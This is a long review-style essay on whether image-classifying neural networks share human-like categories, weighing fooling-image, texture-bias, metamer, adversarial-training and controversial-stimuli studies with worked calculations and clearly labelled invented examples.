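But the selection doesn't explain why agreement on the worst images was so low. If every image that the network labels a penguin has to look like one to people, then even the least penguin-like of the five should. Looking for the worst image can turn up a counterexample to a claim about every image, but it doesn't reliably measure how much agreement usually depends on the image.

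The estimated gap between the best and worst images is about 35 to 46 points. Dividing it by 2.33 roughly corrects for the selection and gives a standard deviation of about 15 to 20 points among images of the same category, or more if the voters didn't always identify the true extremes. Two random images of one category would then typically differ by around 20 points. That is much smaller than the fall from 75% to 17% for the tile roof, but still large given that the network is more than 99% confident in both images.

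In his review, Firestone noted that he and Zhou had used the images Nguyen and colleagues displayed, whereas Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers had looked for undecipherable ones. He thought the interesting question was whether the algorithm tends to produce undecipherable images or a mixture. He and Zhou had already reported in 2019 that people actively rejected the network's label for a small minority of images, and had suggested that a person might always have to check which images are truly undecipherable. He therefore saw Experiment 2 as confirming their prediction. He also pointed out that agreement was above chance when the best and worst images were combined.

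He was reviewing an earlier version, in which the researchers had picked the images themselves. The reviewers suggested polling other people instead, and the published experiment did. Polling doesn't seem to have weakened the effect. The experiment in *Humans Cannot Decipher Adversarial Images* used the images that the researchers considered best and worst. With 201 participants, it found a *t* of 17.41, which corresponds to a *d* of about 2.5. The published version found a *d* of 3.15, though the two may have differed in other ways. Firestone's point about the combined average probably still holds too, since the estimates above put that average at 32% to 34%.

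Dujmović and colleagues replied that he had mistaken the purpose of the experiment. They wanted to know whether people and networks agree on certain categories or only on certain images. For that question, it matters that the choice of images within a category affects agreement, not whose choice is better.

I think this answers Firestone's claim that there was nothing to disagree about, because a mixture of decipherable and undecipherable images is compatible with either view of categories. It doesn't answer the complaint about bias. In the same reply, they say that "best" and "worst" were unfortunate labels and that they only wanted an alternative image for each category, but they could have picked one at random from the other four.

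For these ten categories, Nguyen and colleagues seem to have displayed some of the more recognisable images, so Firestone's sample may have been less neutral than he assumed. With random foils, agreement for the displayed images was 49.8%. If they had been typical of their sets of five, agreement should have been about a third, roughly midway between the levels for the best and worst images. Instead it was close to the level estimated for the best.

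### What an unrecognisable image can show

Even if a second fence image, selected fairly, were meaningless to people, that wouldn't show that the network lacks the human idea of a fence.

A toy network could compute its fence score from only two features, each between 0 and 1. One is a mesh that people can see, and the other is a faint texture that means nothing to them.

$$z_{\text{fence}} = 12 \times \text{mesh} + 12 \times \text{texture}$$

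If the other 999 scores are 0, an image with a full mesh and no texture has a score of 12 and a confidence of 99.4%, and so does an image with the full texture and no mesh. People would recognise the mesh as a fence but not the texture, so they would agree with the network only on the first image, even though the network can identify a fence from the mesh alone.

The collapse shows that the network has an extra sufficient feature. It doesn't show that the shared one is missing.

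How much this supports the hypothesis depends on what counts as "human-like". A texture image refutes the claim that people and the network label every image alike. It also refutes the claim that they give the same features the same weights, because people give the texture no weight. People also nearly always need to see something like a mesh to call something a fence, but the toy network doesn't. That leaves only the weaker claim that people and the network share an important feature of fences. An experimenter could test that claim by adding the mesh to images or removing it and checking whether the network's score changes along with people's judgments.

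A positive result would be more informative than a negative one. If five separate searches were free to use any feature sufficient for the label "fence", and all five produced something people called a fence, it would suggest that few features that people wouldn't recognise can lead the network to that label, or at least few that the search can easily find. But the search favours certain kinds of picture, so the recognisable fences might partly reflect that bias.

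### Comparing categories with images

A fair comparison of variation between and within categories needs several images per category, chosen without regard to how good or bad they look. The agreement rates in this table are invented to illustrate such a comparison, with chance at 25%.

| Category | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-link fence | 90% | 85% | 88% | 92% | 80% | 87% |
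| Computer keyboard | 80% | 20% | 60% | 35% | 25% | 44% |
| Penguin | 30% | 25% | 20% | 28% | 22% | 25% |

The usual summary is the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of the total variation that lies between categories. It is near 0 if images of the same category are no more alike than images of different categories, and 1 if all images of a category get the same agreement. For *k* images per category,

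$$\text{ICC} = \frac{MS_B - MS_W}{MS_B + (k-1)\,MS_W}$$

$MS_B$ measures the variation between categories. The three category means differ from the overall mean of 52 by 35, −8 and −27 points. Squaring these differences, adding them up, multiplying by 5 (the number of images per category) and dividing by 2 (one less than the number of categories) gives 5,045.

$MS_W$ measures the variation within categories. The squared differences between each image and its own category's mean add up to 88 for the fence, 2,570 for the keyboard and 68 for the penguin. Dividing the total by 12 (15 images minus three categories) gives about 227. The intraclass correlation is therefore

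$$\frac{5045 - 227}{5045 + 4 \times 227} \approx 0.81$$

The correlation of 0.81 supports the hypothesis less strongly than it appears to, even though about four fifths of the variation is between categories. Only the fence shows consistent agreement. Results for the penguin images are just as consistent, but they are at chance, and they raise the correlation because people do equally badly on all of them. The keyboard has a mean well above chance, yet one of its images is below chance and another is exactly at chance.

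The hypothesis therefore requires both a high intraclass correlation and high agreement in the shared categories, including on their less recognisable images. The fence meets the agreement requirement, with a minimum of 80%, but the keyboard does not meet it.

Comparing only the averages for the best and worst images can hide differences between categories. The best images average 67% and the worst 40%, but the keyboard accounts for nearly three quarters of that 27-point drop. Someone who saw only the two averages might conclude that agreement depends on the image and overlook the result for the fence.

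Leaving out the fence, as the real experiment did, would have an even bigger effect. With only the keyboard and the penguin, the intraclass correlation falls from 0.81 to about 0.26. Removing images that obviously depict their category can therefore make agreement seem to depend on the individual image rather than the category, because the category with consistent agreement is gone.

A real study would need many more than three categories. Even under the standard assumptions, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.81 runs from about 0.40 to 0.99, and the keyboard's much larger spread violates one of those assumptions. A good design might look like this:

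- **Categories.** The experimenter draws perhaps 50 at random from the 1,000, and adds the fence and the keyboard as named test cases. No category drops out because its images are too easy.
- **Images.** A program picks five at random for each category. Dujmović and colleagues obtained 10,000 images from ten independent runs of the algorithm for a later experiment, so a large enough stock already exists.
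- **People.** Each person sees only one image per category. Otherwise someone who recognises the first fence could guess that a similar picture is another fence.
- **Foils.** The wrong answers resemble the category and stay the same for all five images, so a change in agreement can't come from a change in foils.

The experimenter should also check that people know the labels. In his review, Firestone objected to "lesser panda" as a label in another of the experiments, because many people know the animal only as a red panda. Dujmović and colleagues replied that agreement was also at or below chance for familiar labels such as "golden retriever" and "soccer ball", and that anyone who knows what a panda is could tell it from a centipede. That is a reasonable defence of their average, but in a comparison between categories, an obscure name would lower agreement on all five images and look just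 like a difference in representation. Asking people to label ordinary photographs with the same choices would reveal the problem.

Finally, the five images have to look different from one another. If all five fence images are nearly the same mesh, high agreement on all five is hardly more informative than high agreement on one.

### Newer networks

No one appears to have published a repetition of Experiment 2 with a network from 2025 or 2026, so the direct evidence comes from images evolved to fool a 2012 network design.

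In the closest recent study, by Reznik and colleagues, people chose between two networks' conflicting labels. The researchers used an image generator trained on ImageNet, so the pictures contain object-like forms instead of abstract patterns. For each combination of two networks and two labels, they ran at least eight searches and kept the three images with the strongest disagreement. No one selected images by eye, which avoids the main weakness of the best-and-worst design.

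The study covers only eight categories, but every network gave each label to 63 of the images designed to make it disagree with another network, and ten people judged every image. That would be plenty of data to compare results between and within categories, but Reznik and colleagues break their results down by network, by how much people agreed and by how confident they were, not by category.

Average agreement of about 50% for each network doesn't settle whether the networks share human-like representations for some categories but not others. The average would also be 50% if agreement were 80% for four categories and 20% for the other four. Agreement stayed near chance even on images where all ten people chose the same label, between 45.3% and 54.5% depending on the network, but those averages could hide a similar split.

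The data are public, so someone could check by comparing how often people choose "lion" when only a given network gives that label with how often they choose it when only its rival does. If people chose "lion" much more often in the first case, that would mean the network is closer to people on lions than its rivals are. If all the networks were equally close, the comparison would show no difference. Calculating agreement separately for each label wouldn't be enough, because people might prefer "lion" to "garbage truck" for most of these pictures, and agreement on lions would then be high for every network.

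Such an analysis would still leave out the examples that suggested the hypothesis. The eight categories are four animals (indigo bird, tailed frog, golden retriever and lion) and four vehicles (container ship, garbage truck, race car and military plane). None is as easy to depict with a simple repeating pattern as a fence or keyboard.

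## Why the agreeing images show repeated patterns

A chain-link fence is a diamond mesh and a computer keyboard is rows of small rectangles, so drawing one small piece and repeating it nearly produces the whole object. This could explain why people recognised the fence image, and to a lesser extent the keyboard image, even if the network doesn't represent either category as people do. Perhaps the algorithm that made the images is good at drawing meshes. Or perhaps networks identify most things by texture, and fences are among the few that people identify that way too.

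### What the generator can draw

Indirect encoding tends to produce regular shapes, which could also explain why two other images, the monarch butterfly and the spotlight, are highly recognisable. A butterfly is symmetrical and a spotlight is a bright patch that fades outwards, and the encoding's Gaussian curves easily produce both. Texture is a less natural explanation for the spotlight.

But the generator can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't determine the labels. If the network's fence score had nothing to do with meshes, the mesh would have been just as likely to be labeled "penguin" or "volcano".

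A simplified version of the search shows how the generator and the network combine. Suppose a program makes pictures at random and keeps those that get high confidence for a label. Let *g* be the share of all its pictures that people would recognise as the labelled object, *a* the chance that such a picture gets high confidence, and *b* the chance that any other picture does. The share of recognisable pictures among those it keeps is

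$$\frac{g\,a}{g\,a + (1-g)\,b}$$

Suppose the network treats fences and penguins alike, with *a* at 50% and *b* at 0.1% for both. If 5% of the generator's pictures look like fences, people will recognise 96% of the fence images the network keeps. If only one picture in 10,000 looks like a penguin, they will recognise 5% of the penguin images. These numbers are invented, and real evolution builds on earlier pictures instead of sampling at random. But a contrast like the one that suggested the hypothesis can arise even if the network represents the two categories in the same way.

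To check whether the repetition came only from the generator, Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the repeated elements by hand. The results suggested that the network also contributes, because repetition raises its confidence. People would probably respond the same way to extra keys on a keyboard, which make it more convincing, but not to a second beak on a penguin.

Repetition doesn't guarantee agreement, even for a category with an obvious pattern, as Dujmović and colleagues found with their second tile roof image.

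### Cue-conflict images

The texture explanation draws heavily on work by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the texture of another, to make cue-conflict images such as a cat with elephant skin. Ten people and four networks sorted 1,280 of these images into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

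AlexNet, the design that the fooling images were evolved to fool, therefore had the weakest preference for texture of the four.

The categories were five animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant) and eleven kinds of man-made object (airplane, bicycle, boat, bottle, car, chair, clock, keyboard, knife, oven and truck). Geirhos and colleagues chart the results for each category but give numbers only for the averages. Each category supplied the shape for 75 conflicting images and the texture for another 75, but "texture" meant different things for different categories. For animals it was usually a patch of skin or fur. Most man-made objects have no such surface, so the researchers used photographs of many copies side by side, such as rows of bottles. A network that answers "bottle" when given this texture may therefore be responding to the shape of the small bottles in it.

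The keyboard is an especially awkward case because even a single keyboard is made up of many repeated keys, so its texture is a large part of its shape.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that some of the images don't really contain two competing cues. In one, elephant texture completely hides a keyboard shape. Asked to name both the shape and the texture in such images, 22 people got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures, with large differences between categories. People's apparent preference for shape may therefore partly be a failure to recognise the texture. When convolutional networks could choose from all their labels, their first choice matched the shape on 4% of images and the texture on 21%, so on most images it matched neither.

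A simpler test by Geirhos and colleagues is more relevant to the fence image. They showed people 48 texture images with no conflicting shape, three per category, and people recognised almost all of them. The networks did too, but the researchers had chosen the images because the networks recognised them. People may prefer shape when they have a choice, but they can name an object from texture alone, which is all the fence image gives them.

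### Silhouettes and surfaces, object by object

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018), Baker, Lu and colleagues tested VGG-19 on pictures that people could easily name by shape. The table shows how often the right label was among the network's top five.

| Picture | Man-made objects | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette filled with another object's surface | 7 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
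| Glass figurine | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Outline drawing | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Black silhouette | 13 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

The network recognized an abacus and a trombone covered with the surfaces of other objects nearly as well as it recognized ordinary photographs. But its top guesses for an airplane covered in otter fur were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook". It recognized only two figurines, a grand piano and a great white shark, and labeled a glass goose a "web site". It also recognized only two outlines, a beer bottle and a coffee mug. It labeled a simplified black silhouette of a bear "warplane" and "stretcher".

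For silhouettes filled with another object's surface, VGG-19 gave the shape's label a higher probability than the surface's label for 14 of the 20 man-made objects, but for only three of the 20 animals. Baker and colleagues suggest that surfaces are a poor guide to many man-made objects, since a sofa can have any pattern, whereas leopards all have similar fur. By that reasoning, a network should learn to identify chain-link fences by their mesh, which hardly varies.

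Success with one picture didn't always extend to the category. VGG-19 failed on all five of the additional glass pianos the researchers tried, the same problem as with the second tile roof.

A further experiment altered six silhouettes that the network had recognised, either by rearranging their parts or by making their outlines jagged. Ten people saw each set, for one second per picture.

| Object | People, rearranged | VGG-19, rearranged | People, jagged | VGG-19, jagged |
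|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camel | 40% | In top five | 100% | Missed |
| Hammer | 10% | In top five | 100% | Missed |
| Microphone | 40% | In top five | 90% | Missed |
| Warplane | 20% | In top five | 90% | Missed |
| Shirt | 20% | Missed | 100% | Missed |
| Violin | 40% | In top five | 70% | Missed |

The network misclassified only one of the rearranged pictures, a shirt, and even then "sweatshirt" was among its top five labels. Baker and colleagues concluded that the network uses short stretches of contour but not their overall arrangement.

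Six objects are too few to compare categories, and none of them is a pattern like the fence, but the experiment suggests why the fence might be different. Rearranging the parts of a camel destroys what people recognise, whereas a rearranged piece of mesh still looks like mesh. A network that ignores arrangement will therefore match people's responses to fences but not to scrambled camels, even though it processes both in the same way.

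### Removing one cue at a time

These older results come from networks designed between 2012 and 2015, and researchers now dispute the texture account even for those networks. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that a preference between conflicting cues doesn't show which cue a network needs. Style transfer also spreads the texture over the background, which gives texture an advantage. People in the original study answered by clicking on icons of the objects' silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

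They instead removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs in 16 categories and tested 20 people and a range of networks. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the squares. A 3 × 3 grid mainly disrupts the overall shape, and a 6 × 6 grid disrupts the parts as well. To remove texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges. Each figure is the accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of the accuracy on the originals.

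| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| DeiT, a transformer | 94% | 73% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that networks like ResNet-50 rely mostly on local shape, because the fine shuffle hurt the basic ResNet-50 far more than smoothing did. Smoothing should have hurt it most if it depended mainly on texture. Kim and colleagues doubt this method too, because it didn't show the expected shift towards shape in networks trained specifically to use shape.

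The texture and local-shape accounts differ less for a fence than they seem to, because its mesh is a texture made of one repeated local shape, the crossing of two wires. Burgert and colleagues count repetitive patterns as texture, but a filter that keeps edges probably leaves the wires visible. A network could therefore recognise fences by their mesh whether networks rely more on texture or on local shape on average.

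Their breakdown of ImageNet's 1,000 categories is more informative. Local shape mattered more than texture for 88% of the categories. They list corn, bookstall, spider's web, zebra, guacamole and stone wall among those that depend unusually little on local shape. People might also recognise most of these from a jumble of pieces. The fence and the keyboard aren't among the examples, and people weren't tested on the 1,000 categories, so the breakdown supports the texture explanation only indirectly.

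CLIP, a vision-language model that learns to match pictures with their captions, came closest to people on nearly every measure. Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from language encourages more human-like representations. DeiT, which learned without captions, was only slightly further away, so the captions may not be the main reason. Kim and colleagues found a reliable preference for shape in all three versions of OpenCLIP they tested when they used a new set of images, but in only one version when they used the older cue-conflict images. These results are averages over categories, so a model can match people's average exactly and still rely too much on patterns for some categories and too little for others.

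### Categories that people also know by their texture

Kim and colleagues tested ten categories that people recognise mainly by texture, including honeycomb, dishrag, strawberry, brain coral and cheetah, and ten that they recognise mainly by shape, such as clock and hourglass. For the texture images, they cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them so that no outline remained. People identified 87% of these images. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet ranked the right label first for 63% on average.

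The two figures aren't directly comparable, because people saw examples beforehand and chose from a limited set of categories. But together they are good evidence that both people and networks can recognise some categories from a rearranged pattern alone. The researchers chose the categories for their distinctive textures, so the results don't show how common such categories are. One of them, the strawberry, is also among the few fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues considered recognisable.

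A network can recognise repeated patterns from small patches of an image. BagNet-9 bases its answer on patches of 9 × 9 pixels and can't use the relations between distant parts of a picture. Kim and colleagues scored each network by the rank it gave the right label, with 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. BagNet-9 scored 0.72 on textures such as honeycomb and brain coral, higher than the 0.57 of an ordinary ResNet-50, but it scored only 0.05 on shapes, where ResNet-50 scored 0.56.

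### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The most direct way to check the generator is to show people a random sample of its pictures before the network has selected any. This gives an estimate of *g* for each category. Comparing the odds that a picture is recognisable before and after selection then isolates the network's contribution, *a*/*b*.

In the invented example, selection raises the odds of a recognisable fence from 19 to 1 against to about 26 to 1 in favour, and the odds of a recognisable penguin from 9,999 to 1 against to about 20 to 1 against. Both are 500-fold increases, so the network favours both equally. If the real increase were much larger for fences, the difference couldn't be due to the generator. This would be hard to measure because people would have to look at a great many abstract patterns to find the few that happen to look like penguins.

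Making fence images with several generators would be another way to test this. One generator could be the usual indirect encoding, another could draw single objects on a plain background, and a third could produce natural-looking pictures, like the one Reznik and colleagues used. If the generator determines which categories are recognisable, those categories should change with it. If texture does, they should mostly remain categories that people know by their pattern, provided the generator can draw the pattern. A generator trained on photographs needs care because it has learned what penguins look like and may draw a good one with little guidance from the network.

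Experimenters could also manipulate the texture itself:

- **Shuffle the fence image.** If people and the network both rely on the mesh, cutting the picture into squares and rearranging them should make little difference to either.
- **Cut an elephant out of the mesh.** This puts the pattern in conflict with a shape, which the original fence image doesn't do.
- **Change the network's training.** Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which raised its share of shape answers from 22% to 81%. If the agreement depends on texture, fence images evolved for this network should be less recognisable, unless the mesh is coarse enough to survive the repainting.

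### Whether a shared texture is a shared representation

If texture explains the agreement, the network doesn't need a special, human-like way of representing fences. It may look for local patterns in every category, and people also recognise fences by their pattern. The hypothesis could still be true as a description, since agreement would be consistently higher for some categories than for others. But the difference would depend on a feature that many categories share, and one could predict much of it by asking people which objects they can name from jumbled image patches.

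A network and a person can agree in this way and still label other images very differently. A person would probably call an elephant-shaped piece of mesh an elephant made of chain-link, while a network that relies on the mesh would call it a fence.

The repetition fits much better with the claim that the same features are enough for both people and networks to apply the label. Rearranged patches of honeycomb are often enough for both to recognize honeycomb, and the mesh may be enough for a fence. The network can still have other sufficient features that people lack, and its confident labeling of static as a fence suggests that it does.

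People know more about fences than their texture, so a network that detects only the texture may not see the same similarities among fences that people do. Even if the mesh is too fine to see in a distant view, people can still tell from the posts and the setting that it is the same kind of thing as the close-up. A network that compares only patterns would group the close-up with a fishing net.

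## Images made by other methods and from other networks

The evolved patterns came from one kind of search and targeted a network with a 2012 design. If that network shares the category "chain-link fence" with people, other methods should also produce fence images that people recognise. If the agreement came from the pattern generator instead, it should disappear when images are made without that generator.

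### Digits and static

In their Experiment 3, Dujmović and colleagues compared four kinds of image that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved. Two kinds targeted a network trained on ImageNet, and two targeted a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. For each network, one kind had regular patterns (indirect encoding) and the other looked like static (direct encoding). The analysis covered 198 people, who saw ten images of each kind and chose from ten fixed labels, so chance was 10%.

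Mean agreement was about 26% for the ImageNet images and close to chance for the digit images. Agreement was statistically indistinguishable from chance for digit static (p = 0.31) and reliably above chance for the regular digit images, though the effect was modest (*d* = 0.44). Guessing on ten images gives scores with a standard deviation of about 9.5 points. If people's scores varied that much, their mean agreement on the regular digit images was around 14%.

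People know what a 7 looks like, so obscure labels can't explain the low scores. A more likely reason is that the digit network only has to tell ten shapes apart. A little ink in the right place could be enough to separate a 7 from nine other digits, while a network that has to separate a baseball from 999 other categories may need something as specific as red stitching.

People could still have agreed with the network on a particular digit even if average agreement was at chance. Dujmović and colleagues found that the agreement on ImageNet came from a subset of the images, but they again used only one image of each kind per category.

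For Experiment 4, they made their own static using the network's gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the target label's confidence. The program starts from random noise and repeatedly takes a small step:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log p_k(x_t)\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after *t* steps, $p_k$ is the confidence for the target label, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The program stops when the confidence passes 99%.

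The result can still look like noise because tiny changes to many pixels add up, as they do in a simple classifier that only weighs pixels. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colours has 150,528 numbers. If the average weight has a size of 0.01, and the program moves every number by 1% of the range from black to white (0.01) in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. If all 1,000 scores started at 0, this raises the confidence above 99.9%, and a person would hardly notice the change to the image.

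200 people saw three of these images at a time, next to five photographs of the target category, and chose which of the three contained the object. Agreement was at chance (33%) for static made with AlexNet and for static made with ResNet-18, a newer network. When each image was tested separately, none had agreement significantly above chance. The separate tests are more informative than the average because a single category that people recognised would have stood out.

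Zhou and Firestone earlier concluded that agreement extends to static and digits. In their experiment on static, mean agreement was 29%, compared with 12.5% by chance. But their static came from the evolutionary search, which may leave faint cues such as an overall tint. The gradient method can work without such cues because it can add up thousands of tiny changes.

The gradient method is also biased. It stops at the first image that passes the threshold, and when it starts from pure noise, that image will nearly always look like noise. The results therefore show only that the networks have some sufficient features that people can't see, at least for the categories tested.

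### Images that fool ten networks at once

Some of those invisible features may be specific to one network, so Experiment 5 used images that fool many networks. Zhou and Firestone had conjectured that such images would tend to look like their targets to people.

Dujmović and colleagues searched 10,000 evolved images for ones that at least nine of ten networks put in the same category with high confidence. The ten included AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The researchers kept 20 images, for which the median confidence was 92.61%, and showed people each one with four labels.

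With random foils, agreement was well above the chance level of 25%, much as in the researchers' first experiment on foils. With look-alike foils, it was slightly but reliably below chance (*d* = 0.31). Guessing on 20 images gives a standard deviation of 9.7 percentage points, so mean agreement was probably about 22%. The researchers chose the foils using labels that twenty other people had suggested for each image, so this score probably understates how much the images resemble their targets.

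They also calculated how often two randomly chosen observers would give the same label. Two networks agreed more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed about 10% of the time. The 10% figure is hard to reconcile with a mean agreement of about 22%. Nearly all the networks gave the label in question, so a figure near 20% would fit better. Either figure is far below 90%. People agreed with each other more often than with the networks.

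However, the first author had removed any image that was a real exemplar of its category before the experiment. As in the earlier experiments, this excluded the cases that would support the hypothesis. A shared category should produce images such as an evolved fence that nine networks and every person call a fence, and Zhou and Firestone's conjecture also predicts such images.

The paper doesn't report how many images were removed, which could matter a lot. Suppose that ten of 30 candidates were removed, and that they were images of fences, strawberries and similar things, on which 90% of people agreed with the networks. Mean agreement for all 30 would have been about 45% instead of 22%, and the results would have split neatly into categories with high and low agreement. Experiment 5 is good evidence that networks can share features that people don't use, but it can't show how many categories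 people and networks share.

### Model metamers

A fooling image needs only one sufficient feature. Model metamers largely avoid this weakness.

In colour science, metamers are physically different lights that look the same to people. A model metamer is an image that differs from a photograph but produces nearly the same activity in a chosen layer of a network. *MAME*, a study that uses human feedback to search for metamers, explains that if different inputs produce the same output from a system, they must share whatever the system is sensitive to.

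Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made them as follows:

1. The program runs a photograph through the network and records the activity *A* of every unit in one layer.
2. It runs an image of random noise through the same network and records the activity *A′* in that layer.
3. It calculates the mismatch, $\lVert A-A'\rVert / \lVert A\rVert$, and changes the pixels slightly to reduce it. The network itself stays fixed.
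4. It repeats this for 24,000 steps.
5. It keeps the image only if the match is far better than for random pairs of photographs and the network puts the image in the same category as the original.

For example, the toy network from the discussion of the second fence image computes its fence score as 12 times the visible mesh plus 12 times a texture that means nothing to people.

| Image | Mesh | Texture | Fence score |
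|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a fence | 0.8 | 0.6 | 16.8 |
| Metamer matched on the features | 0.8 | 0.6 | 16.8 |
| Metamer matched only on the score | 0.4 | 1.0 | 16.8 |
| Fooling image | 0 | 1.0 | 12 |

A metamer matched to a photograph on the network's features has to contain as much "mesh" as the photograph, by the network's measure. If people see no mesh in the metamer, the network is measuring something other than what people call a mesh. An unrecognisable feature-matched metamer is therefore much stronger evidence against a shared representation than an unrecognisable fooling image. Matching only the final scores is a weaker test, because extra texture can make up for a missing mesh.

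Feather and colleagues used 400 photographs, 25 from each of the 16 categories in the cue-conflict experiments on texture and shape. The categories include keyboards. People saw each photograph or metamer for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked one of 16 icons. About 20 people took part in each experiment, and chance accuracy was 6.25%.

People easily recognised metamers from the early layers of five standard networks, since those layers keep almost the whole image. Recognition fell from layer to layer and was close to chance for the final layers, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks still recognised their own metamers as accurately as the original photographs. Networks trained without category labels gave similar results. So did networks trained to rely less on texture, which suggests that reliance on texture isn't the main source of the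 mismatch between networks and people.

Other networks also generally failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 layers from many networks, how well people recognised a layer's metamers correlated strongly with how well other networks did on average. Much of what separates a network from people therefore also separates it from other networks, as Carter and colleagues found for sufficient pixels.

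Feather and colleagues published recognition rates averaged over the 16 categories, which could hide an exception. If people recognised 80% of keyboard metamers and guessed on the other 15 categories, the average would be 10.9%, which is hard to tell from chance on a chart.

They did check whether people's answers followed a consistent pattern, by comparing the confusions made by one half of the participants with those made by the other half. They found no reliable pattern for late layers. A strong advantage for keyboards should have produced one, because both halves would have identified keyboards correctly far more often than any other category. But the test compares all 256 combinations of true and chosen category at once, so it could miss a modest advantage for a single category.

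### Networks trained on their own mistakes

Adversarial training makes networks harder to fool. At each step, the program alters a training photograph slightly, in the direction that most increases the network's error, then trains the network to label it correctly. This makes the network less likely to rely on features that a tiny change can reverse.

Adversarial training also brings networks closer to people. Feather and colleagues found that it made metamers from late layers significantly more recognisable for both AlexNet and ResNet-50, though never as recognisable as photographs. Training with random changes of the same size didn't have this effect. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those hardest to fool didn't have significantly more recognisable metamers.

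In an experiment on metamers from versions of AlexNet, Feather and colleagues collected enough answers to compare individual images. They selected some metamers that every viewer recognised and others that none did, all made from photographs that everyone had recognised. This variation could reflect differences between categories or between photographs of the same category. The experiment used 25 photographs per category and its data are public, so the intraclass correlation could help to separate the two.

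In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used adversarially trained networks to change what people see. They altered photographs of animals so that a network would label them differently, then showed each altered photograph to people for 200 milliseconds. People chose from nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect.

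The size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the image's 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Gaziv and colleagues' main limit was 30, compared with a typical distance of about 130 between two ImageNet photographs. Spread evenly over the image, a change of 30 would shift each number by about 0.08, or 20 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale. That is visible, but far too little to replace one photograph with another.

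With this limit, people chose the network's target category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes designed with an ordinary ResNet-50 had no such effect, and neither did blending in a real photograph of the target category up to the same limit. The adversarially trained network had evidently learned features that people also associate with categories such as "crab" or "dog".

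The most interesting results for the hypothesis come from images that started as noise, since these are closest to fooling images. People chose the target 70% of the time on average, but Gaziv and colleagues note that the method often failed to produce a convincing image for some target categories. If people were at chance on two of the nine categories, they would have to average about 87% on the other seven, which is the kind of split the hypothesis describes. However, Gaziv and colleagues report numbers only for the averages, and an image could also fail because the search got stuck, which would be little evidence of how the network represents the category.

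Reznik and colleagues' 2026 results are compatible with this success, even though they also used adversarially trained networks and found that people agreed with each network only about half the time. Their images came from searches for disagreement between two networks, so features that both networks share with people couldn't favour either network's answer. In the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, those same features are enough to make people choose "crab". Adversarially trained networks can therefore share a good deal with people and still place the boundaries between categories differently.

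### Making networks disagree

In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) had earlier proposed comparing two networks as models of human vision by testing people on images that the networks classify differently. If one network classifies an image as a 7 and the other as a 3, people can't agree with both, so their answers must count against at least one of the networks.

To find such images, they defined a score for each pair of networks, A and B, and each pair of categories, *a* and *b*:

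$$c(x) = \min\{\,p_A(a),\; 1-p_A(b),\; p_B(b),\; 1-p_B(a)\,\}$$

Suppose network A gives 90% to "7" and 5% to "3", while network B gives 80% to "3" and 10% to "7". The four terms are 0.90, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.90, so the score is the lowest of them, 0.80. The score is high only if each network gives a high probability to its own category and a low probability to the other's. The program starts from noise, follows the gradient of this score, and keeps images that score at least 0.75.

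They also replaced softmax, which makes ordinary confidence scores hard to interpret, with an independent probability for each category, so a network can assign high probability to several digits in an image or to none. People also rated each category separately, from 0% to 100%.

In the first experiment, 30 people rated 720 images on which nine digit classifiers disagreed, along with 100 ordinary digits. When the search looked for images that two standard classifiers would label differently, both classified images that are meaningless to people as digits. Even a network also trained on many non-digits did this, so the lack of a "none of these" option in training isn't the whole explanation.

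The best predictor of people's ratings was a generative model, which learns what images of each digit look like instead of only what separates one digit from another. When the search looked for images that this model and a standard classifier would label differently, the results were almost always recognisable as the digit given by the generative model. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' explanation of fooling images, because a model that has learned the whole object is less likely to classify an image from a single distinguishing part.

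The second experiment used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories. Sixty people took part, in two groups that saw different sets of 420 controversial images. A hybrid of a classifier and a generative model predicted people's ratings best overall, followed by two adversarially trained networks. On the controversial images alone, these three did not differ significantly. No model in either experiment predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of the other participants' ratings did.

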